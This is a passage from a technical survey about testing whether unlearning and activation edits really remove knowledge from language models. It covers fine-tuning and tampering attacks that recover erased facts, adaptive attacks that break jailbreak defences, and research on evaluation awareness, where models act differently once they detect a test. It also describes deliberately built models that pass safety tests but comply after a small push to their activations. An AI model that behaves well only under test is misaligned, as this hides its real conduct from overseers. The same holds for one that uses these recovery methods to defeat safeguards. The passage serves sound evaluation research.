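Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed their experiment to distinguish recovering information from teaching it. They define removal using a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should be the same, apart from chance, as they would have been if the other answer were true. Formally, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) must be zero.

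Nobody can compute this for a large network, so they approximate it with the attack that Xiao and colleagues later adopted, which fine-tunes the unlearned model on most of the removed facts and tests it on the rest. The facts, such as the years of unrelated events, must not help anyone guess one another. The training can undo a general habit of withholding such facts, but it should not teach the ones in the test. Most of their experiments used the language model Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. They tried three methods: RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers. Their measure was

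recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same attack.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. These facts were tested with questions about the years of historical events, general exam questions, and a version of the hazardous-knowledge test without overlapping questions. The figure applies to methods from 2024, and some newer ones have done much better against attacks of this design.

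The ratio makes no correction for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 70.4%. The recovery rate is 88%, but it falls to 83% if the 25% expected from guessing is first subtracted from both scores. A model with no knowledge left would still have an uncorrected recovery rate of 31%.

Deeb and Roger ran two controls on a fourth dataset, made up of random birthdays for invented people. Llama had never seen these birthdays, so they could run the attack on a model that had not been taught them, and the model's best score was 31.2%. They also built a model that was certain to be hiding the birthdays, by training only the first half of its layers to teach it the dates and then only the second half to suppress them. Accuracy fell to 35%, and the attack quickly raised it to 83%. So the attack finds hidden facts and teaches few or none,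 at least for birthdays. For the other datasets, they had no untaught model to compare with and relied on choosing facts that seemed unrelated.

When they taught a model the birthdays in the ordinary way and then unlearned them, the recovery rate for two of the three methods was below 35%. That is almost no recovery, because a model never taught the birthdays scores 31.2%, which would already count as a recovery rate of at least 31.2%. The first version of the paper reported the opposite. In a post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, Roger explains that the original dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays, and that fixing this changed the result. He suspects that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from the original training. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which add their facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning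 look more effective than it is.

Another reader of the post objected that perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a hole of the same shape, so that a model given a few facts could infer the rest. Roger replied that people misusing the model might exploit such a hole too. This seems right, since an attacker who can rebuild the facts that way has gained something from the model.

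### A model that never saw the data

The most direct baseline for unlearning is a model trained from scratch on everything except the data to be forgotten. An evaluator runs the same attack on this reference model and on the edited one, and the difference in success is the attacker's advantage.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) removed particular training images from image classifiers, then fine-tuned the classifiers only on the remaining images. Accuracy on the removed images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. It stayed at 50% in the reference model, so the fine-tuning had not taught the classifiers anything about those images, and the edited classifiers must have retained information about them.

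Sometimes an attack does no better against an unlearned model than against one that never saw the deleted data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes an attack that restores a deleted class to a ten-class classifier. The attack raised accuracy on the deleted class from zero to 32.0%, averaged over the ten possible choices of class, in models unlearned by simple fine-tuning, and it reached 32.7% in models that had never seen the class.

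Raw recovery can overstate what an attacker gains from an edited model. In an invented example, an evaluator asks an edited model 1,000 four-option questions about a removed subject, and it gets 25% right. After fine-tuning on related texts, it gets 60% right, but the reference model gets 56% right after the same fine-tuning. The attacker therefore gets only about 40 more correct answers from the edited model than from the reference model.

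The reverse can happen when most targets are alike. Suppose a model is trained on the records of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom carry a rare gene variant, and a developer then makes the model unlearn the records. An attacker asks the model about each patient.

| Model attacked | Right about the 950 without the variant | Right about the 50 with it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 950 | 0 | 95.0% |
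| Edited | 915 | 40 | 95.5% |

As in the census, the average advantage is small even though the edited model leaks information about the people who differ from the rest. The advantage is half a percentage point overall but 80 points for carriers. The attacker doesn't know who the carriers are, but the model answers "yes" for 75 patients, 40 of whom carry the variant, so a "yes" raises the probability that a patient is a carrier from 5% to 53%.

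### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning turns the comparison with a retrained model into a guarantee. Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed the idea in 2019, borrowing the form of differential privacy. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, A the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. In the version with a small allowance δ, the requirement is that for every set S of possible models,

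Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε and δ both zero, the edited model has exactly the same distribution as a retrained one, which researchers call exact unlearning.

The guarantee covers anything an attacker does with the edited model's weights, including further training. An attack that would succeed with probability p on a retrained model succeeds with probability at most e^ε × p + δ on the edited one. If p is 56%, ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the limit is 62%. Neither this guarantee nor Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' covers an attacker who infers the information from related facts or uses a copy of the model from before the edit.

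Certification requires a proof about the training and unlearning algorithms, and Guo and colleagues' method was for linear classifiers. For large networks, evaluators usually check whether the edited model behaves like a retrained one, and the result depends on what they compare. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined edited models that matched the reference on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings of the same facts, the edited models' loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability. *AI Engram* (2026) adds that a model may match the reference's outputs while its internal representations still carry information about the forgotten data.

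*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a test that requires no retraining and so takes little compute. It splits the forgotten data in half and uses HSIC, the dependence measure from concept erasure, to check whether the model's outputs on the two halves are related. The premise is that training on examples makes the model's outputs for them depend on one another, and that successful unlearning removes this dependence. Because the test looks for traces of particular training examples, it would not show whether someone can still get hazardous knowledge from the model.

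### When there is no data to leave out

The reference model is well defined when a patient withdraws a record, because it is clear which data to leave out. For a concept or a behaviour, there may be no clear set of data to leave out. Almost every text about people carries some information about gender. A model could learn to deceive from novels, court reports or the rewards it received in later training, and leaving out every text in which somebody lies would also remove much of what it needs to recognize a lie. The choice of what to leave out changes the reference model, and therefore the measured advantage of the attacker.

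Deeb and Roger's definition needs a fact that could have been otherwise, though it does not need a set of documents. The World Health Organization could have been founded in 1949, but the ability to write code has no alternative to compare with. Their experiment has the same limit, because coding is hard to divide into parts where knowing one does not help with the others. Roger suggests treating a skill as a collection of facts, such as the syntax of Python, but a model that knows half of a language's syntax can probably guess some of the rest.

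Evaluators can sometimes choose another baseline. Evaluations of concept erasure use a constant guess, which requires labels but no retraining. Tang and Khanna compared their edited models with the original ones under the same relearning attack. This estimates how much deception models learn from the attack, but not how a model that had never learned to deceive would respond to it. For hazardous biology, a model trained on filtered data is a reasonable baseline, though the measured advantage then depends on what the filter removed.

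## What evidence supports a claim against a stronger class

A successful attack gives only a lower bound on what a class of attackers can do. An upper bound requires a proof, which holds only as far as its assumptions do. Failed attacks can substitute for a proof only if they are a fair sample of what the class could attempt. Defending a claim about a stronger class therefore mostly means finding a proof whose assumptions someone can check, or making a credible case that the failed attacks are representative.

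### From an attack to a bound

Differential privacy turns a successful attack into an exact lower bound. Suppose an attacker examines a model and says whether Alice's record was "in" or "out" of its training data. The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the attacker says "in" when the record was in, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often it says "in" when the record was out. The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy applies to every set of outputs, including the set that makes this attacker say "in". So

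TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, and therefore ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

With a TPR of 20%, an FPR of 1% and δ equal to zero, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3. If the record is in half the time, this attacker is right in only 59.5% of cases, but its "in" guesses are right 20 times out of 21. An attacker with the same accuracy that made both kinds of error equally often would give a lower bound on ε of only about 0.4. Auditors can use the same formula for certified unlearning, with edited models in place of "in" and retrained models in place of "out".

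Counting failed attacks supports a much narrower claim. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is (1 − p)^300, which is below 5% when p is above 1%. An evaluator who sees no success in 300 trials can say, with 95% confidence, that this attack succeeds at most about 1% of the time on targets like those tested.

A different attack may succeed far more often. In the automated prompt search described earlier, the model unlearned with RMU revealed the answer to one in 400 plain questions. At that rate, 300 plain questions would produce no leak 47% of the time, yet the search found a leaking prompt for 16.5% of the questions. The trials also have to be independent, which 300 rewordings of three questions are not. Even a true leak rate of 1% offers little protection if the attacker can retry, since 100 independent attempts would produce at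 least one leak 63% of the time.

### Six attackers against one proof

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) measured how close real attacks come to a proved bound. They audited DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy. DP-SGD limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise at every step. In the audit, one program built two datasets that differed in a single example, the trainer secretly trained on one of them, and a second program guessed which. They ran most experiments 1,000 times and converted the second program's error rates into a lower bound on the privacy loss, ε, allowing for chance. Then they repeated the audit with stronger attackers.

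| What the attacker can do | Data | Proved ε | Lower bound from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the final model's outputs for one ordinary example | Photos | 4 | 0.31 |
| Insert a crafted example and see the model throughout training | Shopping records | 2 | 0.25 |
| Also change the crafted example as training proceeds | Shopping records | 2 | 0.37 |
| Alter the training updates directly and choose the whole dataset | Built for the attack | 4 | 3.6 |

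The other two attackers fit between these. One inserted a crafted example but saw only the final model, and did almost as well as the attacker in the second row. The other altered the updates on an ordinary dataset and did better than the attacker in the third row.

The attacker in the last row is unrealistic. It picks data that the model already labels perfectly and sets the learning rate to zero, so the ordinary examples cannot disturb the planted signal. But the proof covers this attacker too, and the result shows that the proven limit on leakage can be tightened almost no further without narrowing the class. It also shows that the auditing method can find a leak nearly as large as that limit.

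The 0.31 in the first row is harder to interpret. Nasr and colleagues suggest that either the proved bound may be pessimistic for an attacker with so little access, or the attack may be weak. The number of trials also limits the result. At face value, the attack's TPR of 1.7% and FPR of 0.2% would put ε at 2.1 or more. But those rates amount to about 17 hits and two false alarms per 1,000 trials, too few to estimate the ratio precisely, so the result falls to 0.31. With that many trials, even an attacker who guessed right every time could not have shown an ε above 5.6. Anyone who reports a reassuringly small ε from an audit should also report the largest ε the audit could have shown.

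Representation edits seldom come with a proved bound to test an attack against, but an evaluator can instead plant a leak of known size and check how much of it the attack recovers. Deeb and Roger tested their fine-tuning attack this way, on a model known to contain hidden birthdays.

### The most exposed target

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person is in the training data. In a test that averages results across 50,000 people, an attacker's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most one in 50,000, so the defence looks nearly perfect even though that person has no privacy.

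Real data has a milder version of this problem. In a test on 20,000 image classifiers trained on random halves of a dataset, a standard attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% detected training images 4% of the time on average, but detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. By the formula above, these rates imply an ε of at least 3.7 and at least 6.9, respectively.

Few evaluators can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues plant canaries, examples designed to be as exposed as the worst real ones. With 500 deliberately mislabelled images, 64 models were enough to come close to the worst case. (Taking the 500 most exposed real images instead gave only 63%, because exposure drops off quickly after the first few.)

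They then tested five defences without a proof, using canaries and, where they could find one, an attack adapted to the defence. The attacks detected between 2 and more than 50 times as many members among the canaries as among ordinary images, and the defences' ranking changed. One defence, which trains the released model only on synthetic images, had looked like one of the most private but ranked second worst, with a TPR of 72.2%.

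The right canary depended on the defence. Another defence, SELENA, trains its final model on each example using only the predictions of models that never saw that example. Mislabelled canaries gave a TPR of 13.8%. When each canary had a near-duplicate elsewhere in the training data, the TPR rose to 52.7%, because the wrong label reached the final model through the duplicate.

The comparison also shows that a defence can protect much better than its proof guarantees. The attack's TPR was at least 5.5 times lower against a version of DP-SGD with an ε above 100 million, which is too large to guarantee anything, than against other defences of similar accuracy.

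The equivalent for unlearning would be to plant facts and then try to recover them after the edit. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from the original training, so facts planted that way could be among the hardest to recover. Planting them early in training, and repeating some of them in many forms, would probably give a fairer test.

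### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to suit it. Researchers learned to insist on testing against such attackers while studying adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice much but enough to make a classifier get them wrong. The standard attack calculates a gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change with each pixel, and uses it to change the image in ways that increase the error.

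Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven worked by making the gradient useless, for instance by cleaning up the image with a step that has no gradient. Such a step barely changes the image, so an attacker can run it normally but leave it out when calculating the gradient. They used this and similar tricks to break six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

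Their paper also lists checks for whether an attack is underperforming. The attack should succeed more often as the attacker's limits loosen, and it should always succeed when there are no limits. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. If any of these checks fails, the evaluator needs a better attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.

Asking developers to try adaptive attacks did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more defences whose developers had tried such attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

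*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language model defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads. One of them, Circuit Breakers, is a representation edit. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that rely on carefully arranged prompts, a fixed list of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers in a contest with over 500 participants also got past the defences in every scenario they faced.

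In 2026, researchers also found this gap in unlearning and privacy. GCG, a common automated attack that swaps tokens in a prompt until the model gives the wanted answer, had reportedly failed against RMU. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore uses a version of GCG redesigned for unlearned models, which recovers behaviour that the ordinary version cannot.

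*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attackers who look for signs of training data in a tokenizer's vocabulary. One defence deletes rare tokens, but the best adaptive attack still scored 0.761 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stronger deletion lowered the score to 0.591 but required removing about 115,000 tokens.

Calling an attack adaptive does not make it strong. *RepSelect* (2026) tests its unlearning method against an "adaptive" attack that was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case. Xiao and colleagues call their activation-copying attack strictly stronger than fine-tuning, and against gradient ascent it restored nearly all the lost accuracy. But the attack had a weaker result against their best method on the cyber questions. This is one of the warning signs from 2018, so the result is weak evidence that the method would withstand an attacker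 who knows it well.

### Testing a model by tampering with it

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether the results of attacking a model's activations and weights predict how well unseen prompt attacks will do. For a model that the public can reach only through prompts, this approach resembles how engineers test structures under heavier loads than they expect in use.

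They used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from one version of Llama 3 and saved eight checkpoints from each. Adding one publicly released model gave them 65 models to test. They ran five attacks that changed the prompt and six that changed the model itself, including disturbing its activations, deleting its least important weights and fine-tuning it. The table shows accuracy on the hazardous biology questions for some of the methods. Random guessing would score about 25%.

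| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

ELM trains the model to imitate someone who does not know the subject. Representation rerouting pushes the representations of hazardous text away from their original directions. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, but the resistance this produces is of little use because the model could hardly hold a conversation afterwards.

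The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also ran a prompt attack that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. So if fine-tuning recovers little, prompts will probably recover little too. But if prompts recover little, that does not mean fine-tuning will. With representation rerouting, the best prompt brought the score only to 28%, while fine-tuning brought it to 66%.

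Milder tampering better predicted how the models ranked. Deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text tended to work best on the same models as the prompt attacks did, including the secret prompt attack. Che and colleagues also used sets of four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts. The correlation between prediction and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. The gain was modest, but another prompt attack might have added even less, because the five they used had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another.

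Tampering was also quick. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The texts came from the non-hazardous set, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers.

All 65 models descend from one original, and most come from different stages of the same eight methods, so the evidence is closer to eight independent cases than to 65. Tampering results on these biology questions also predicted little about the models' scores on a different biology test.

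Tampering is a real threat to models with public weights, because anyone can modify them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, with 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. Models were scored from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests. The reported result for each model was its highest score among attacks that reduced its general ability by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74, including five with added defences. The limit on lost ability excludes cases where a model complied with everything but had become too incompetent to help anyone.

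Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compared developers' claims with outsiders' results. Developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas the best defences that outsiders had tested held for only several hundred. Developers usually attack their own defence with settings chosen in advance, and an attacker is free to look for better ones. (Most of these defences train a model to refuse, which leaves its knowledge in place. The results therefore don't contradict the much longer resistance of models that never saw the material.)

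### What each step up requires

The theorem that would extend a claim from linear probes to all probes assumes that the edited vectors are independent of the concept. This assumption is hard to check because a dependence can be undetectable in a small sample but detectable in a larger one, as happened with the edited tweets.

An edit can be designed to be easy to check. If its output takes only eight possible values, an evaluator can count how often each occurs for women and for men. If no frequency differs by more than half a percentage point and the two groups are equally common, no function of the output can identify gender correctly more than 51% of the time. Such a coarse output would lose most other information. For ordinary vectors, the evidence has to come from training new probes of several kinds, including some that the eraser did not train against, on increasing amounts of data.

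Extending a claim from one layer to the whole model means giving the attacker the activations from every layer at once. Only the linear guarantee carries over automatically, so the evaluator has to train nonlinear probes on the combined layers and token positions. The same probes should succeed easily when given a layer from before the edit. If they don't, their failure on the edited layers is uninformative.

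A whole model also has more routes to a concept than any single kind of attack covers. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) tested edits that erase objects and art styles from an image generator. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept in the resulting images.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized input | Adversarial prompt | Finishing a partly made image |
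|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% |

An evaluator who had used only adversarial prompts would have rated RECE about as safe as gradient ascent. The last column is harder to interpret because the unedited model made the first 10 of 50 steps. The picture therefore already contained traces of the concept, and even a model that had never learned the concept might sometimes complete the picture. Gradient ascent's 3.2% suggests that this doesn't always happen, although that method also badly damaged unrelated concepts. Lu and colleagues conclude that no single evaluation is enough. A developer can therefore reserve at least one type of attack that plays no part in designing or tuning the edit, preferably one chosen by someone else.

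Certified unlearning is the strongest support for extending a claim from adversaries who control prompts to adversaries who can change weights, because its guarantee survives any further training. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a theorem that limits how much forgotten material can return when someone changes the weights by a bounded amount. The theorem extends to models that are statistically indistinguishable from one that never learned the material, which is what certified unlearning provides. In the paper's example with image classifiers, most unlearning methods looked successful until small changes to the weights brought the forgotten class back.

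A certificate supports the claim only if someone proves that the algorithm actually run meets it, and a bound on how far the weights move protects only against attackers who stay within that bound. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently certify that any unlearning method in use has removed knowledge rather than hidden it. Without a proof, the best available evidence comes from fine-tuning attacks by outsiders who know how the model was edited, search for the most effective settings, and run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge for comparison.

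A claim about larger budgets needs measurements of how attack success varies with effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) plots the share of successful attacks against the computation they used, and reports how much computation it took to reach 50% success. If an attack never reaches 50%, the paper records the required computation as infinite, which means only that it was more than the evaluators used.

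A single measurement can also rank attacks wrongly. Suppose one attack always works on 10% of questions and never on the rest, while another works in 5% of attempts on every question. The first has the higher success rate after one attempt (10% versus 5%), but the second has the higher rate after 50 (92% versus 10%). *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports similar reversals in real jailbreaks.

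The same paper proposes predicting the result of many attempts from a few. It fits a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, to the estimated variation in the chance of success between questions. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of questions on which every attempt has failed shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). If α is 0.5, making four times as many attempts halves that share.

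The forecast depends on the shape of the curve near zero, which is hardest to estimate from a few attempts. A beta distribution also implies that enough attempts will eventually recover the answer to every question, which may be too pessimistic if the model has lost some answers. But the forecast may be too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the attacker keeps using the same attack, and an attacker with a large budget can use part of it to find a better one.

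## Which class fits which safety claim

A safety claim about an edit is true only if certain attackers fail, so a developer can tell from the claim which adversary class it requires. Four common claims require very different classes, and in two of them the attacker is the model itself.

| Claim | Can compute | Knows | Can access | Can spend | Succeeds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not use this concept | Whatever the layers after the edit compute | What those layers learned in training | All activations after the edit | One run of the network | The output depends on the concept |
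| With this edit, the test shows how the model behaves in use | Whatever the whole model computes | Its training data, perhaps including accounts of tests | Everything in the test's input | The length of the test | Behaviour in the test differs from behaviour in use |
| The hosted model is safe | Any program that writes prompts | Public information, including how the edit works | Prompts and answers | All users' attempts together | The answers help more than other available sources |
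| The published weights are safe | Any program, including further training | The same, plus any data the attacker can collect | Every weight and activation | Whatever the attacker can afford | The model saves effort compared with the alternatives |

### "The model does not use this concept"

Suppose a company edits layer 10 of a hiring model to hide gender, then says that the model does not use gender. Let R be the edited activations and F the computation of the later layers, so the model's output is F(R). If a simple rule g can predict gender from the output, then applying F and then g predicts gender from R. A guarantee about R extends to the output only if the family of predictors it guards against includes F followed by g. Linear guardedness is too weak unless F and g are both linear.

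In a language model, R must also include the vectors at every token position, because later layers can use any that the company leaves unedited.

If the weights stay fixed, F contains a single function, and the company can skip the guarantee and compare the model's outputs directly. If the company plans to retrain the later layers, F must contain every function those layers could learn.

Even full independence would not quite establish the claim, because earlier layers may already have used the concept. Suppose those layers give a score of 1 to women who apply to be nurses and men who apply to be surgeons, and 0 to everyone else. They pass on only the score. If both professions have the same number of applicants, and half of each are women, then half the women and half the men score 1. The score is therefore independent of gender, and no function of it can reveal anyone's gender, even though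 every applicant's score depended on gender. The company would find this dependence by changing the gender in an application and checking whether the score changes.

Someone could also wrongly conclude that a model uses gender. If most qualified nurses in the data are women, a model that chooses nurses only by their qualifications will choose mostly women, so a probe could predict gender from the model's choices.

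### "With this edit, the test shows how the model behaves in use"

Language models can often tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and then cause harm. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's text referred to being tested so often.

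One response is to steer the model during the test by removing a vector that represents "this is a test". The edit is then meant to make the test informative, and the claim is that

|Pr[harm | test, edited] − Pr[harm | use, unedited]| ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is at most

|Pr[harm | test, edited] − Pr[harm | use, edited]| + |Pr[harm | use, edited] − Pr[harm | use, unedited]|.

Any remaining evaluation awareness can enlarge the first term, and side effects of the vector can enlarge the second. For the first term, the attacker is the whole model, even if it has no intent, and it can pick up any cue in the input, including cues that a linear probe would miss. An auditor usually can't measure either term before release, because nobody has yet seen the model in use.

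Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, got around this by training a model whose behaviour in deployment they already knew. They first trained it on two sets of documents about itself. One set described it as writing Python type hints (notes in code that state what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. The other described it as recognizing that a particular cue always means it is being evaluated. They then used expert iteration to get it to write type hints in evaluations. This method samples many answers and trains the model on the ones that show the wanted behaviour. The finished model wrote more type hints in evaluations than in deployment.

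Steering made this model behave in tests as it would in deployment, even with the cue present. Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before any of the extra training, so it could not simply have captured the habit of writing type hints in tests. Heidari and colleagues reuse the method, averaging the difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair contrasts a prompt for a stated real user with one for a stated AI evaluator.

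This is good evidence that such a vector can work, but the model had learned one harmless habit from documents that explicitly linked that habit to tests. A model that developed evaluation awareness in ordinary training might respond to many cues, and in ways nobody has thought to check.

### Different vectors give different answers

Real models have no known answer to compare results with. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a test, but the rate rose to 8% when researchers subtracted an evaluation-awareness vector. The post treats 8% as the more realistic figure. That may be right, but subtracting the vector could also have made the model behave worse for a reason unrelated to evaluation awareness.

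Later work makes that explanation hard to dismiss. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested nine ways of building such vectors on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5, including four from Anthropic's system cards (safety reports published with its models). Only one of those four, which contrasts fiction with reality, transferred to Kimi, and it tied awareness to harmfulness. A vector introduced in the paper could raise or lower awareness, but it reduced harm at every strength tested, so awareness alone cannot explain the reduction. Two auditors using different vectors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

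An edit may also target more than one idea at once. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B on a safety dataset. The model sometimes treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its limits. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A vector that suppresses both ideas could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which idea was more common before the edit.

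An auditor can look for side effects by applying the vector to ordinary conversations with real users, where it should change almost nothing. That check would miss a side effect that appears only in dangerous situations, which are the ones the auditor cares about.

### Awareness that the model does not mention

How often a model mentions a test is weak evidence of whether it has detected one. Heidari and colleagues examined six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In every model, a linear probe at the best layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt above a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing.) But a separate language model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

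The probe's score for a prompt also barely predicted whether the answer would mention a test. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for most of the models a random direction did at least as well. Steering towards "test" made the models mention tests more, but steering the other way had little visible effect because they hardly mentioned tests without steering. An auditor therefore learns very little from seeing no mention of a test after steering a model.

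Some newer tools are designed to read a model's awareness of being tested directly from its activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions contained signs of awareness more often for test transcripts than for real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. But the descriptions sometimes contain false details, and nobody can check them against what the model "believes".

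Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports this tool's readings on transcripts that had already raised concern, mostly from an early version of the model. In some, the readings indicated that the model had recognized a test, and it behaved well without mentioning the test. In others, they indicated that the model had recognized a test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. So awareness of a test does not always make a model look safer than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test.

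It is unclear how much evaluation awareness changes the behavior of the newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices, and cheema reasonably asks Anthropic to publish one. Without it, readers can't tell whether to trust the audit more or less.

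Training can change what internal readings show, so an auditor has to recheck a probe or vector on each new version of a model.

Auditors can also change the test instead of the model. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) does this for audits in which one model invents a scenario and simulates the environment for another. Having the auditing model compare and revise its drafts made the scenarios more realistic for all four models tested, and those models mentioned tests less often. Changing the test avoids the side effects of a vector, but the model may still have noticed the test without mentioning it.

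So far, the evidence supports a claim about a particular vector, a particular cue and a model trained to respond to that cue, but not the claim that steering makes tests of an ordinary model informative.

### The audit gap

A test can mislead even if evaluation awareness plays no part. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built models that refuse harmful requests about as reliably as the safety-trained originals, but comply after a small change to their activations. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the behavior that ordinary tests certify and the behavior that an intervention can reach. Neither fixed jailbreak prompts nor a fixed probe on activations consistently distinguished the built models from the originals.

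The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests. The last row gives the number of fine-tuning steps on harmful examples needed to reach 80% compliance.

| Test | Gemma, original | Gemma, built | Llama, original | Llama, built | Qwen, original | Qwen, built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13% | 5% |
| Optimized change at one layer | 3% | 54% | 9% | 86% | 48% | 82% |
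| Push along a "harmful" direction | 0% | 96% | 8% | 83% | 17% | 88% |
| Steps to 80% compliance | 10 | 5 | 16.7 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The push in the third row was only 6% as long as a typical activation. A random push of the same length had no effect on the built Gemma and Llama models and almost none on Qwen. If a vector used to steer against evaluation awareness happens to overlap with a harmful direction, the steered model may misbehave a great deal in the test but never in use, and a comparison with random vectors would not reveal the mistake.

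Jiang and colleagues built these models on purpose, and all three are small. When they ran the same tests on four released models with safety training, none showed a large gap. The clearest sign was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after a harmful push and 8 of 60 after a random one. The result therefore proves that ordinary tests can miss this weakness, but not that the weakness is common. (*Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, uses "audit gap" for something else, the difference between the access that laws presume and the access that outside verifiers can actually get.)

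Only someone with access to a model's internals can run such interventions. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need this access because evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests based only on outputs.

### A hosted model

Users of a hosted model choose its inputs and see its answers. They can use software to write prompts, share successful ones and draw on outside knowledge. The developer, which keeps the weights and controls how the service splits text into tokens, can also limit attempts, close accounts and withdraw the model.

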